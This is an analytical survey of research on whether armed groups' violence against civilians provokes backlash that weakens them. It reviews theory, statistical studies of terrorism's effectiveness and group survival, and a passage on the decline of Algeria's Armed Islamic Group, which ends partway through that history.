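# Backlash against indiscriminate violence and the decline of militant groups

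## How violence against civilians can turn people against an armed group

In the study of civil war and terrorism, backlash occurs when an armed group's violence provokes a reaction that weakens the group. Insurgents are usually smaller and poorer than the states they fight. Most survive because they live among civilians who feed them, hide them or at least keep quiet about them, and killing civilians puts that support at risk. Some groups lost it and collapsed, but others killed civilians on a large scale and survived, and a few won.

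Whether violence turns civilians against an armed group depends largely on how the group chooses its victims. The usual terms come from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, whose book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) calls violence selective when the people using it try to establish each victim's guilt. Violence is indiscriminate when they choose victims by place or group membership, or do not choose at all. For civilians, the practical difference is whether obedience keeps them safe.

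Whether violence is selective or indiscriminate does not depend on how many people it kills. The Vietcong, the communist insurgents of South Vietnam, killed selectively, yet may have assassinated as many as 50,000 people over fifteen years. Outsiders also misjudge individual massacres. When Mau Mau rebels killed 74 men in the Kenyan village of Lari in 1953, most accounts called the attack indiscriminate, but the historian David Anderson later found that the attackers had gone to the homesteads of chiefs, headmen and militia leaders and left the neighbours alone. Kalyvas had made a similar case about massacres in Algeria in a 1999 article. Local people's beliefs about how victims were chosen matter most. A group that shoots people more or less at random can still frighten a village into obedience if the villagers assume that the dead had done something to provoke it.

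### What a group needs from civilians

Armed groups want recruits, money, food and shelter from civilians. An IRA man quoted by Kalyvas said that "the community fed us, hid us, opened their homes to us". Armed groups also want silence, which nearly everyone in a village can give or withhold. A rule of thumb in the literature puts active supporters at about 5 percent of the population, and the rest matter mainly because they could inform on the group. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with insurgents. The soldiers had far more firepower but could rarely find the insurgents, a problem that one conversation with a good informer can solve.

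Support here means what people do, whether they act from conviction, for pay, because a brother joined or because they are afraid, so it is not evidence of loyalty. A rice farmer in the South Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa could sit through a Vietcong rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next day, and each side would count him as a supporter.

Armed groups differ in how much they depend on support, meaning the share of what they need that they can get only if other people give it willingly. Rebels who conscript their fighters at gunpoint depend on it less, as do rebels with a rich patron. *Loss of external popular support can hasten the demise of a VEO* (violent extremist organization), a 2012 literature review from the American terrorism research consortium START, notes that money from a state or a global network may replace popular backing. Such money may also give a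 group less reason for restraint.

### Why people help whoever controls the ground

Kalyvas argues that most people in a civil war have weak political preferences, or preferences they would rather not die for. They help the side that controls the place where they live, because it can protect and punish them. In Nicaragua in the 1970s, the Sandinista guerrillas drew support from mountain districts while the government held the towns. After the Sandinistas took power, they held the towns, and many of the same mountain districts backed the contras, the rebels fighting them.

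No side has enough people to guard everywhere, so each uses threats to extend its control. A threat works only if people can avoid the penalty by complying. Selective violence meets that condition, since a villager who does not inform can expect to live. But if violence is indiscriminate and the obedient die as often as the disobedient, obeying does not make people safer, and the other side may offer better protection, such as a weapon, a warning or a place to hide. In German-occupied Poland, members of the resistance were in some ways safer than bystanders because they often carried much better identity papers, had answers ready for the police, and belonged to an organisation that would try to get them out of prison.

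Indiscriminate violence also tends to harm the wrong people, because the innocent see no reason to flee. About 70 percent of the inhabitants of El Mozote, El Salvador, had left before soldiers massacred the villagers in 1981, and those who stayed were the least politically committed. Killings that people consider unfair make some of them angry enough to take risks they would otherwise refuse, though Kalyvas adds that this anger leads to armed resistance only where an organisation can make use of it.

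This backlash depends on civilians having someone else to turn to. In October 1941 a fledgling partisan group in northern Greece killed some German soldiers, and German troops burned two villages, Ano Kerdilia and Kato Kerdilia, and shot all 207 of their male inhabitants. In response, men from the surrounding villages set up watch posts to keep the partisans out and handed a few of them to the Germans. By 1943–44 similar reprisals no longer had this effect. The Germans were no gentler, but the partisans were now organised well enough to protect civilians and punish collaborators, which gave villagers an alternative to siding with the Germans.

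Most of Kalyvas's cases concern governments and occupying armies, because insurgents usually know the villages better and have less need to kill indiscriminately. The reasoning also applies to rebels, with the state, a militia or a rival group as the alternative protector. It implies that rebels who massacre villagers in a region the state has abandoned may avoid a backlash, but may lose the region once soldiers or armed neighbours offer the villagers protection.

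Kalyvas himself calls the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires a conjecture. He thinks the anecdotal evidence strongly favours it, but in 2006 he could cite no controlled comparisons of outcomes with and without such violence. In *Micro Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2012) still called for more systematic research on where his predictions hold.

*Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) reduces the core of the argument to a small game. An armed group controls a territory to a degree α, between 0 and 1. When someone helps the enemy, the group settles on a suspect, and α is also the probability that it has the right person. Killing the right person prevents a loss of s, while killing the wrong one prevents nothing and adds a loss of c, because it alienates people whose goodwill the group needs. The group therefore kills when αs is greater than (1 −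 α)c, which means when α is above c/(s + c). A potential informer gains r if he gets away with it and loses his life, valued at 1, if he does not, so he stays quiet when α is above r/(1 + r). Killings happen when α is between those two thresholds.

Some invented values show how c, the harm a group suffers from its mistakes, affects when it starts killing. If s is 0.5 and r is 1, informing stops at α = 0.5. With c at 0.4, the group does not kill until it can pick the right suspect 44 percent of the time. With c at 0.1, it starts killing at 17 percent, when about five suspects in six are innocent.

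### Withdrawal of support and mobilization of opponents

Backlash damages an armed group in two ways, which often occur together. One is that people withdraw their support and stop giving the group recruits, money, shelter or silence, which can happen without any public sign. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used declassified counts of the tips that Iraqi and Coalition forces received each week in 13 provinces of Iraq, over 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008. Each civilian whom insurgents killed brought about 0.5 more tips the following week, and each civilian whom the Coalition killed brought about 0.8 fewer. In the median week in which insurgents killed civilians, they killed four, which predicts two extra tips, or roughly a tenth of the weekly average. A single tip often led to a raid that captured weapons or a prominent insurgent. The difference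 in size between the two effects is statistically uncertain, but the response to insurgent killings may be smaller because informing was dangerous, while nearly everyone already kept silent. Wright, Condra and colleagues, in *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, found that civilians in Afghanistan also responded to abuse by insurgents by giving intelligence to the security forces. The pattern is not universal, since Shaver and Shapiro cite work by Jason Lyall on the Chechen war that points the other way.

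The other way is mobilization of opponents, in which people, governments or foreign powers organise and act against the group. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about the group, and those who mobilize may never have supported it. In Chechnya in 1995, a rebel leader entered a village and killed a man in front of his family. Within three months, the man's son had raised a small force and killed the rebel leader in an ambush. He later fought for the Russian side. Something similar happened on a larger scale in the Chinese Civil War, when Communists killed members of the landed gentry simply for being gentry. Rival families formed a coalition against the Communists, and because the gentry knew exactly whom to strike, their reprisals eventually halted the Communist peasant movement. The party then forbade indiscriminate killing.

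Civilians often mobilise against a rebel group in self-defence militias, which are armed, locally organised and usually backed by the state. Militiamen's motives are as mixed as those of rebels. Some want a salary and some have no choice, but Kalyvas suspects that revenge matters more to militiamen than to rebels.

Either form of backlash can split the group. Commanders may blame one another for the killings or for the losses that follow, and a faction may leave or change sides. Defection means leaving a group or helping its enemy, whether the defector is a fighter, a faction or a civilian. Even a few defectors can be dangerous because they know how the group works. The START review describes a spiral in which former members help the government, more members leave, the group goes into hiding and loses touch with its remaining supporters, and its leaders make worse decisions.

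### Why groups attack civilians anyway

Rebels need information to target violence selectively, and that information is hard to get. They tend to kill indiscriminately where they have the least of it: in cities that the government holds, in villages that have armed themselves, and in areas where the state has destroyed the rebels' local committees. Because rebels are weak in these places, it is hard to tell whether the killing caused the weakness.

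Some leaders attack civilians because they expect to gain from it. Kydd and Walter argued in 2006 that terrorism often works, citing, among other examples, the Philippines, which withdrew its troops from Iraq nearly a month early after extremists kidnapped a Filipino truck driver. Others hope to provoke the government. Armed leftists in Argentina tried to goad the army into indiscriminate repression that would drive the public towards revolution, but when the army responded this way, it destroyed them. Competition between armed groups can also lead to attacks on civilians, because a spectacular attack can draw recruits and donors away from a rival, and a village that feeds the rival becomes a target.

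In other cases, the leaders may not have wanted the killing, or may have been unable to stop it. *How Terrorism Ends* (Wessel, 2025) cites research by Amira Jadoon and colleagues, which found that a group can lose control of its foot soldiers when governments remove its lower-tier leaders, and that its violence can then become more indiscriminate.

Ideology can also lead to indiscriminate violence, because it can define a whole population as the enemy. Kalyvas is sceptical of it as a general explanation; even the German occupiers of Greece became somewhat more selective in 1944. But his theory excludes groups that want to expel or exterminate people rather than rule them. Such groups do not need their victims' obedience, so losing it does not deter them.

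### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers shows why dependence on support matters so much. Suppose a group gains 100 fighters a month and loses 8 percent of its strength each month to death, arrest and desertion. Its size settles at 1,250, because 8 percent of 1,250 is 100 and losses then equal recruits. Now suppose it massacres civilians.

| What changes | Recruits per month | Monthly losses | Size after a year | Settles at |
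|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 8% | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Recruitment halves | 50 | 8% | 855 | 625 |
| Losses rise | 100 | 12% | 923 | 833 |
| Both | 50 | 12% | 596 | 417 |

The last row shows a group that relies on volunteers. It shrinks to a third of its former size because recruits stay away and because informers and a new militia increase its losses. A group that can abduct recruits, or hire them with foreign money, faces only the higher losses and keeps two thirds of its strength. The decline is slow. The group in the last row still has 596 fighters after a year, so an observer looking six months after the massacre might conclude that it had not weakened the group.

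None of these groups disappears, because the rates stay fixed once they have changed. A group would collapse only if there were a feedback like the one START describes, in which a smaller group is less able to protect its supporters or punish informers, and so loses people even faster.

### Telling backlash from other causes of decline

Many groups have killed civilians and then declined, but that sequence alone is weak evidence that the killings caused the decline. Audrey Cronin's typology, which Wessel reviews, gives six ways for a terrorist campaign to end: the loss of a leader, negotiation, success, failure, repression, and a turn to other activities. Loss of support is only one part of "failure". A review of her book in Middle East Quarterly reports that she thinks groups alienate their potential supporters more often than governments crush them. START rated the claim that losing popular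 support hastens a group's end "anecdotal", because its proponents had listed examples, including the Red Brigades and the Real IRA, without separating the loss of support from the groups' other problems.

Timing can help show whether backlash weakened a group. If it did, tips, desertions and militias should increase soon after the killings, and first in the places where the killings happened. Shaver and Shapiro had enough data to test this closely. They compared each province with itself from week to week, which rules out fixed differences between provinces. They also checked that current tips did not track future deaths, as they might if some slower trend were driving both. Condra, Felter and colleagues, in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, likewise used comparisons across time and place to study how deaths caused by counterinsurgents affected later insurgent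 attacks. The history of a single group rarely offers so much data, but it may still show whether the group was growing or already shrinking when it turned on civilians. If it was already shrinking, the massacres may be a symptom of its decline rather than the cause.

Defectors' accounts of why they left are most useful when they name particular killings and when people who left at different times and spoke to different interviewers agree. Even then, the accounts need some discounting, because people in civil wars have strong reasons to misstate their preferences. A former fighter in government custody will find it easier to talk about disgust than about fear or money.

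Among the rival explanations, repression is the hardest to separate from backlash. In *How Terrorist Groups End*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Jones and Libicki (2008) recommend policing and intelligence over military force. By RAND's count, 40 percent of the groups that had ended since 1968 did so because local police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members, and another 43 percent joined the political process. But police find key members partly through tips, so a group whose neighbours turned it in can be counted as a police success. Informing can also be mistaken for backlash. Neighbours may have started talking only because the police had finally arrived, which Kalyvas's theory of control would predict even if the killings had shocked nobody. The most persuasive evidence of backlash is therefore people turning on a group before the state could protect them, when doing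 so could get them killed.

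## What statistical studies show about attacks on civilians and success

Comparing many groups can help separate backlash from other causes of decline, because some groups attack civilians constantly and others hardly ever do. The best-known comparisons examine whether groups that attack civilians achieve their goals. Fewer examine whether such groups survive, although that bears more directly on backlash. Most of these studies count terrorism, or attacks on civilians in general, because databases rarely record how the attackers chose their victims. Their results therefore mix selective and indiscriminate violence.

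### Do governments give in?

The conventional view in the early 2000s was that terrorism worked. According to *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015), by the political scientist Max Abrahms, the reasoning was that governments would grant a group's demands to spare their civilians more pain. Robert Pape had found that six of eleven campaigns of suicide terrorism between 1980 and 2003 coincided with significant policy changes by the target state.

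Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, ran a broader test on the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001, judging them by their own stated aims. They had 42 objectives, from expelling Israel from Lebanon to establishing Marxism in Greece. An objective counted as a success if the group had achieved all or part of it, even if something else, such as a peace process, might have helped. The groups succeeded 3 times out of 42, or 7 percent. Abrahms called another four outcomes "limited successes", and including them raises the rate to 17 percent. By comparison, economic sanctions, which few people consider a strong weapon, had a success rate of 34 percent in the leading study of them.

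He then divided the groups by whether they had attacked mostly civilians or mostly military and diplomatic targets. The 19 groups that attacked mostly civilians achieved none of their 28 objectives, while the other nine achieved 3 of 14. Hezbollah had two of the three successes, driving international peacekeepers out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and the Israeli army out in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers had the third, winning control of coastal areas of Sri Lanka from 1990.

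Two successful groups are weak evidence. If the choice of targets made no difference, both would fall among the nine groups that attacked mostly military targets about one time in ten by chance. The groups' aims also mattered. Groups that wanted territory succeeded in three cases out of eight, while those that wanted to transform or destroy a country's political system or society failed in all 22. Among the eight territorial objectives, groups that attacked mostly military targets achieved three of five, and groups that attacked mostly civilians achieved none of three. This also suggests that attacking civilians is less effective, but eight objectives are too few to be conclusive.

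Abrahms's explanation concerns the government under attack. He draws on correspondent inference theory, the idea from social psychology that people infer someone's aims from the consequences of their actions. When a group kills civilians, the target country concludes that the group wants to destroy it, whatever the group demands, and sees no point in making concessions. Abrahms traces this reaction in Russia after the 1999 apartment bombings, in the United States after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and in Israel during the first Palestinian intifada.

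Under this argument, a group could fail even if its own supporters stayed loyal, so the 7 percent figure is weak evidence about withdrawal of support. It is more relevant to the mobilization of opponents, since a government that thinks a group wants to destroy it has more reason to fight. The sample also cannot show whether attacking civilians causes groups to collapse, because all 28 were still active after 2001.

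In 2012, Abrahms again compared attacks on civilians with attacks on military targets, this time across 125 campaigns. Governments were far less likely to make concessions to groups that attacked civilians. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of this research, he reached that result after accounting for the group's fighting capacity, its opponent's capacity and the scale of its demands. Accounting for capacity helps address the objection that Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers were simply stronger than most other groups.

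### Rebels who use terrorism rarely win, but their wars last longer

A group that uses terrorism may fail because terrorism is a bad tactic or because fighting a government is hard. To separate these explanations, Page Fortna (2015), in *Do Terrorists Win?*, studied 104 rebel groups that had fought governments in civil wars since 1989, comparing those that used terrorism with those that did not. She controlled for factors that might affect both the choice of terrorism and the outcome of the war.

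Rebels who avoided terrorism won about 20 percent of the time, while those who used it rarely won, according to an account of the research in Slate (2015). Rebels who used terrorism also reached negotiated settlements much less often, and often got less when they did. Terrorism may work slightly better against democracies, but Fortna found that rebels who used it did not win against them either. She accepts that there may be exceptions outside her data, such as the war that ended French rule in Algeria. Slate adds the African National Congress, which bombed civilian targets in the 1980s and later achieved nearly all its goals.

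Fortna also found that civil wars in which rebels used terrorism lasted longer than other civil wars, which is harder to reconcile with backlash. If killing civilians drove away the people who fed and hid rebels, one would expect these wars to be shorter. Fortna's interpretation, given in the Strauss Center's talk summary *Why Do Rebels Resort to Terrorism, and Does It Work?*, is that terrorism may help rebels survive in the short term but undermines their long-term goals through mistrust, lost popular support and spoiled negotiations. On this account, rebels face backlash but can survive it for a long time.

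Most groups that fail to win carry on for years, so failing to win is different from ceasing to exist. The groups in Abrahms's 2006 study had been active since 1978, on average, and had achieved almost nothing. A group can also disband because it got a deal. Backlash weakens a group, so it should raise the risk of defeat or collapse and lower the chance of winning. But many other things would also lower the chance of winning, including a government that refuses to negotiate on principle.

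The length of a war doesn't reliably show how likely the rebels were to be defeated, because wars can also end in a rebel victory or a settlement. The invented numbers below show the chance of each outcome in any one year.

| | Rebel victory | Settlement | Rebel defeat | Average length of war | Share of wars ending in defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels avoid terrorism | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8.3 years | 50% |
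| Rebels use terrorism | 0% | 2% | 8% | 10 years | 80% |

In the second row, the rebels' yearly risk of defeat is a third higher, as backlash would predict, but their wars last longer because terrorism has made other endings less likely. Longer wars are therefore equally consistent with backlash and with terrorism helping rebels survive. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a separate estimate of the risk of defeat.

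### Evidence that terrorism pays

African rebel groups that carried out more terrorist attacks got more talks and concessions. In *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, Thomas (2014) followed 106 rebel groups, 45 of which used terrorism, from 1989 to 2010. For each month of fighting, she compared the number of attacks a group had carried out the month before with whether it held formal talks with the government and how many substantial concessions the government made.

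In Thomas's model, each additional attack was associated with about 16 percent higher odds of talks the following month. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted chance of talks is 30 percent after a month with no attacks and about 88 percent after a month with 20. Months with 20 attacks were rare, however. The average was 0.36, and a single attack raises the predicted chance only from 30 to about 33 percent. Concessions also increased with attacks, and their rate was nearly double after a month with ten. The relationship held when Thomas counted only political concessions, excluding those on food, medicine and security arrangements, for example.

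This seems to contradict what Abrahms found in 2012, but Thomas suggests that they studied different kinds of conflict. Abrahms excluded groups in protracted civil wars of attrition and included groups that attacked across borders, while Thomas studied only groups fighting civil wars and counted only domestic attacks. Her results differ from those of Fortna, who also studied civil wars, because the two measured different outcomes. A government can open talks with a rebel group many times, and even make some concessions, without the group ever winning the war or getting a settlement.

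The attacks Thomas counted also include a good deal of selective violence. Her data cover successful attacks on non-military targets, including assassinations, and government officials and property were among the most common targets. Her theory is that terrorism strengthens rebels when they single out individuals, such as local politicians or people who help the government, because each killing shows that the state cannot protect its supporters. She accepts that indiscriminate attacks can be counterproductive. Kalyvas would expect much the same, so Thomas's results are stronger evidence against the claim that terrorism never works than against the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires.

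Attacks on civilians can also bring in supporters. They can provoke the government into killing civilians itself. Thomas gives the example of Nigeria, where soldiers pursuing the jihadist group Boko Haram killed about 200 people in the town of Baga in 2013. Boko Haram had killed thousands of people, but its recruitment was rising steadily. Rebels can also attack another social group to radicalise the people they claim to represent. They need both tactics most after they lose battles and have to rally support. If this works, a group may lose some supporters and gain others from the same massacre, and the net effect could be a gain or a loss.

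Even when terrorism changes policy, the group responsible may not benefit. Coe and co-authors argue that a government may make concessions that satisfy a group's supporters but not the group. Once the supporters have much of what they wanted, they have less reason to back further attacks. The group would then lose support because its violence worked for its supporters, without any backlash. In a table of outcomes, it would look like a failure, just like a group whose supporters had left in disgust.

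### Does killing more civilians shorten a group's life?

Studies of how long groups survive address the question more directly. Muhammad Asif Nawaz (2017), in a dissertation also called *How Terrorism Ends*, examined 480 terrorist groups active between 1980 and 2011, about half of which had ended by 2011. He calculated the average number of civilians each group killed in its home country and tested whether deadlier groups were more likely to have ended.

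Groups that killed more civilians were more likely to have ended, but the effect was small. In Nawaz's simpler model, each additional civilian death in a group's average raises the probability that the group has ended by half a percentage point. Because popularity and survival may affect each other, Nawaz also fitted a second model that estimates a group's reputation and its end together. In that model, the effect falls to 0.2 points per death and is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. Because of gaps in the data, these models cover about 300 groups. Only 65 of the 480 groups were deadlier than average, so the results may depend heavily on a few extreme cases.

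Nawaz also analysed how long groups lasted. Deadlier groups were less likely to survive, while groups that attacked more often lasted longer. If both results are right, killing civilians harms a group, but attacking often while killing few of them does not seem to. His results for attacks on officials, police and soldiers are less clear. In the simpler model, groups that killed more of these targets were less likely to end, but for the second model the dissertation's table and text report effects in opposite directions.

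His definition of a group's end is also a problem because it counts groups that gave up violence to join politics together with those that the police broke up or that fell apart. For the backlash thesis, these are nearly opposite outcomes. If deadlier groups are less likely to get a political deal, as Fortna found for rebels who used terrorism, then combining the two outcomes hides part of any effect that killing has on collapse.

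By contrast, a study by Brock Blomberg and colleagues, cited in Tokdemir's *Reputation Building as a Strategy for Terror Group Survival* (2021), found that lethal transnational groups were more likely to survive. This does not clearly contradict the other findings, because a group that operates across borders may be able to survive without the goodwill of the people it bombs. Still, published findings differ even on the direction of the effect.

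Tokdemir studied how 443 domestic groups treated the people they claimed to represent. Each group had carried out at least five attacks between 1980 and 2011. He gave each group up to three points for a good reputation, one each for providing public services, owning media such as a radio station, and having a political party or wing. He also gave up to three points for a bad reputation, based on forced recruitment, recruiting children and extorting money. The bad score measures coercion, so a group that massacred villagers but did none of these three things would score zero.

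Groups with a stronger reputation of either kind, good or bad, tended to last longer. Each point of good reputation was associated with about a 50 percent lower risk of ending, and each point of bad reputation with about a 60 percent lower risk. At 15 years, the average age in Tokdemir's data, groups with the highest bad-reputation score had a 78 percent chance of still existing, against 38 percent for those with the lowest. Groups with little reputation of either kind were the most likely to end. Tokdemir reasons that a group needs money and recruits, which it can get by persuasion or by force, and that a group that uses neither runs out of them. This fits the point that coercive groups depend less on willing support.

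Groups with high scores for good reputation were almost four times as likely to end in victory or by joining politics as those with low scores, an advantage that bad reputation did not bring. Tokdemir counts both outcomes as success and classes 37 percent of groups as successful, compared with 7 percent in Abrahms. The difference comes partly from the samples and partly from whether joining politics after a concession counts as winning.

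Some of the link between coercion and survival may reflect reverse causation. A group must be fairly strong to conscript or tax villagers, and one that has lasted ten years has had more time to start a party or a radio station. Using the same measure of bad reputation, Nawaz also found in his simpler model that groups with a bad reputation were less likely to have ended. He thought this counterintuitive, and the effect disappeared in his second model.

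### Groups that were already losing

The most serious problem for all of these studies is that groups do not choose their targets at random. If groups that are already losing are more likely to attack civilians, the attacks will seem to have caused their defeat even if they had no effect.

Suppose there are 100 healthy militant groups and 100 failing ones. Within five years, 10 percent of the healthy groups and 50 percent of the failing ones will collapse, whether or not they attack civilians. If 20 of the healthy groups and 60 of the failing ones attack civilians, 32 of those 80 groups will collapse (40 percent), compared with 28 of the other 120 (23 percent). A researcher who could not tell healthy groups from failing ones would wrongly conclude that attacking civilians nearly doubles the risk of collapse.

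There is some evidence that pressure on a group leads to attacks on civilians. *Carrots, Sticks, and Insurgent Targeting of Civilians*, which uses data on insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012, links government coercion against a group to later terrorism by that group. But the link held only for larger groups, which does not fit the idea that groups resort to terrorism because they are weak. Fortna likewise found that rebels' strength relative to the government had no apparent effect on whether they used terrorism. Religious differences between rebels and government did appear to have an effect, and she has also studied the role of rebels' funding with Nicholas Lotito and Michael Rubin. Her finding on strength makes it less likely that her main result merely reflects weak groups turning to terrorism. It does not rule this out, because a single measure of strength for a whole war would miss periods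 when a strong group was temporarily weak.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Killing many people takes explosives, money and trained fighters, so the deadliest groups may be the most capable ones, and capable groups last longer for reasons unrelated to the killing. This could explain why Blomberg and colleagues found that lethal groups survive. If the deadlier groups in Nawaz's study were also more capable but still ended slightly sooner, the study may underestimate how much the killing harmed them. Adjusting for size and resources helps with both biases, but researchers usually have only rough measures of either.

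| Study | Safeguard against the problem | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Abrahms, 2006 | Separate comparison by type of objective | No adjustment for strength |
| Abrahms, 2012 | Adjustment for the capacity of both sides and the scale of demands | Strength can change during a campaign |
| Fortna | Adjustment for causes of both terrorism and defeat; a check on which rebels choose terrorism | Rebels may turn to terrorism after setbacks |
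| Thomas | Attacks from the month before; adjustment for rebel strength and outside support | Rebels may attack more when they expect talks |
| Nawaz | Joint model of reputation and survival | An average over a group's life hides whether killing or decline came first |
| Tokdemir | Yearly data; adjustment for aims, ideology and the type of state | Stronger groups may find it easier to build either reputation |

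The averages in Nawaz's dissertation are a particular problem for the backlash thesis because they don't show whether the killings came before or after a group began to decline. A group that killed hardly anyone for ten years, lost most of its fighters to the police, and then carried out several massacres in its last few months would have a high average and count as defunct. It would therefore strengthen the correlation, even though the massacres came after the collapse had begun.

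Data that show the order of events are better for testing whether backlash leads to a group's decline. Thomas has monthly data of this kind, but the outcomes she measures are talks and concessions. Shaver and Shapiro's weekly counts of tips in Iraq capture the beginning of a backlash, but not whether the insurgents later collapsed. Connecting the backlash to a collapse requires following particular groups through their massacres to see who left, who informed, who took up arms against them, and when.

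## Algeria: the Armed Islamic Group, 1992–2004

In mid-1994 the Armed Islamic Group (GIA, from its French initials) was the leading rebel force in Algeria's civil war. It had just absorbed several rivals, and some of the country's best-known Islamist politicians had joined it. By 2004 it no longer existed. In between, its members killed journalists, teachers, foreigners, rival rebels and one another, and most accounts also blame them for massacring villagers in districts that had once voted for Islamists. There is good evidence that the GIA's violence turned people against it. But the largest massacres came late, after many supporters had left, and people still disagree about who carried out some of them.

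### From the cancelled election to the merger of 1994

Algeria was a one-party state until 1989, when the government responded to mass riots with a new constitution that allowed other parties. An Islamist party, the Islamic Salvation Front (FIS), won the local elections of June 1990 and then took 188 of 430 seats in the first round of a national election in December 1991. It was heading for a large majority in the second round when the generals stopped the election in January 1992. They forced the president to resign, declared a state of emergency and dissolved the FIS, and a military court sentenced its two leaders to 12 years in prison. *Islamist De-Radicalization in Algeria* (Ashour 2008) reports that the authorities also detained 30,000 to 40,000 supporters and suspected supporters, mostly in desert camps. In 2005 Algeria's president put the death toll of the ten years after the coup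 at 150,000, and other estimates exceed 200,000.

Hafez (2017) argues in *Fratricidal Rebels* that, among Islamists, the jihadi Salafists who founded the GIA in 1992 gained most from the coup. They wanted a state modelled on the first generations of Muslims, considered democracy a heresy and believed that secular rulers would never give up power without a fight. These views kept them on the margins while elections lasted. The coup seemed to prove them right, and it put most of their competitors in prison or exile.

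In May 1994 a smaller armed group and several FIS leaders who were still free, including the preacher Muhammad Said, joined the GIA. The GIA's commander hoped that Said's standing would widen the group's popular support, but he required the newcomers to join as individuals and renounce elections and parliaments. The GIA then declared itself the only legitimate organisation for jihad in Algeria and told every fighter to join. Ashour thinks the FIS leaders probably had practical motives, since the GIA controlled territory in the centre of the country and had many men with experience in Afghanistan or the Algerian army. If so, some of the support the GIA gained in 1994 depended on its strength and was never very loyal.

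FIS loyalists in the east and west of the country refused to join the GIA. In July 1994 they set up the Islamic Salvation Army (AIS), which fought to get the FIS back into elections, while the GIA promised "no dialogue, no ceasefire, no reconciliation". Islamists who disliked the GIA's methods could now turn to the AIS instead.

### Who the GIA counted as an enemy

The GIA began by fighting soldiers and assassinating policemen. In 1993 it started killing government officials, and later members of opposition groups, foreigners, journalists and intellectuals. Its men set up fake checkpoints, where they picked out state employees and shot them or cut their throats. Saboteurs damaged about 950 schools between 1992 and 1995, and between 1995 and 1998 there were about 5,400 acts of sabotage, many of them against power lines, telephones, roads and bridges that the group's supporters used too. Hafez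 writes that from 1995 most of the victims were civilians, killed in bombings, at checkpoints and in attacks on villages, markets and cafés. The GIA was still gaining strength when it added many of these targets, so desperation cannot explain all of the change.

The GIA justified many of these killings through takfir, the practice of declaring other Muslims apostates. Classical Islamic law protects a Muslim's life but allows the death penalty for apostasy, so a group that claims the right to make this judgment gives itself permission to kill other Muslims. In a 1995 tract, the GIA's leader, Djamel Zitouni, declared the whole state apostate, including its ministries, courts, parliament, army and police. The group also held that nobody could be neutral and that public workers shared the state's guilt, so even a teacher who had voted for the FIS and given money to the rebels could count as an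 enemy for going to work.

Tufts University's *Algeria*, an overview of the war, says that in 1995 the GIA declared all Algerians apostates. But that same year the group refused an alliance with a sect notorious for excommunicating other Muslims, and it executed about 100 "takfiris", allegedly for crimes against civilians. By 1997 it was calling whole families apostates. That year it claimed responsibility for killing 31 "convicted apostates" in the village of Ktiten, most of them women and children. They belonged to the extended family of Ali Benhadjar, a commander who had left the group, so obeying the GIA would not have saved them.

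### The purges of 1995–96

Hafez argues that extremist rebels feel most threatened by rivals with a similar ideology. The AIS could tempt GIA fighters to change sides in a way a communist group could hardly have, because it shared their religious language and offered them another way to keep fighting. The two groups' aims were also incompatible. A negotiated return to elections would have restored the FIS and marginalized the GIA's leaders again. Competition for resources explains their conflict less well, since most of the violence was around Algiers, while the country's oil and gas were far to the south and east, guarded by 45,000 troops.

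In the spring of 1995 the AIS published letters condemning attacks on women, children and old people. In May the GIA gave AIS leaders a month to repent and join it. In June it expelled the two imprisoned FIS leaders from its council, where they had held symbolic seats, and threatened opponents at home and abroad with death. In July it killed a founder of the FIS in a Paris mosque. In November it executed Muhammad Said and Abderrazak Rejjam, both FIS leaders who had joined in the merger, and in January 1996 it declared war on the AIS. Later that month, sources close to the FIS abroad accused the GIA of killing 140 of the party's activists, including 40 commanders.

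The purges also frightened the members who stayed. Omar Chikhi, one of the GIA's founders, recalled that members stopped trusting one another and no longer dared to disagree aloud. The leaders banned radios and newspapers and hid religious rulings that criticised them. According to Benhadjar, the leaders killed some fighters for listening to a cassette of the FIS leaders.

Whole units left the GIA. In July 1995 Rejjam and another leader from the merger announced they were withdrawing their groups and accused the GIA of justifying the killing of innocent people. Mustapha Karatali, who commanded a unit near the town of Larbaa, refused an order to attack the families of policemen and soldiers. Zitouni tried to send other units into the area, and Karatali broke away. He later accused the GIA of murdering his men's relatives at fake checkpoints. By March 1996 the London newspaper al-Hayat had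 printed a list of battalions that had left. In July 1996 fighters linked to Benhadjar ambushed and killed Zitouni. By early 1997 there were at least seven factions, according to a leaked Algerian security report.

Some of these accounts come from men who spoke in 2000 and 2001, after the government had offered an amnesty, when they had good reason to present themselves as the decent ones. The announcement of July 1995 is better evidence, because the men who issued it were still at war with the state and could expect no reward from it. Leaving was also dangerous, and the GIA executed Rejjam four months later. The state did not protect the men who broke away, so they were not simply joining the winning side.

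They probably had other motives besides disgust. After executing Said, the GIA released a filmed confession in which a former ally described plots by Said and others to take over the leadership. The group killed this man the next day, so the film is weak evidence. But a struggle for control is plausible, because the merger had brought together people who distrusted one another from the start. Karatali's quarrel with Zitouni was also partly about who would command in Larbaa.

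### Voters and militiamen

Civilians were turning against the GIA as well. It threatened to kill people who voted in the presidential election of November 1995, but turnout was high, and the incumbent, General Liamine Zeroual, won. The following month Abdallah Anas, a member of the FIS executive committee, acknowledged that the GIA's violence had increased support for Zeroual. His statement is somewhat more credible because he had no reason to flatter Zeroual.

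The state also armed civilians in self-defence militias, whose members Algerians called "Patriots". By 1997 the militias had about 150,000 men, slightly more than the army had in 1994. Some formed in Islamist strongholds, and Hafez says that former Islamist sympathisers joined them. These recruits were dangerous to the GIA because they were likely to know which families had sons fighting in the mountains.

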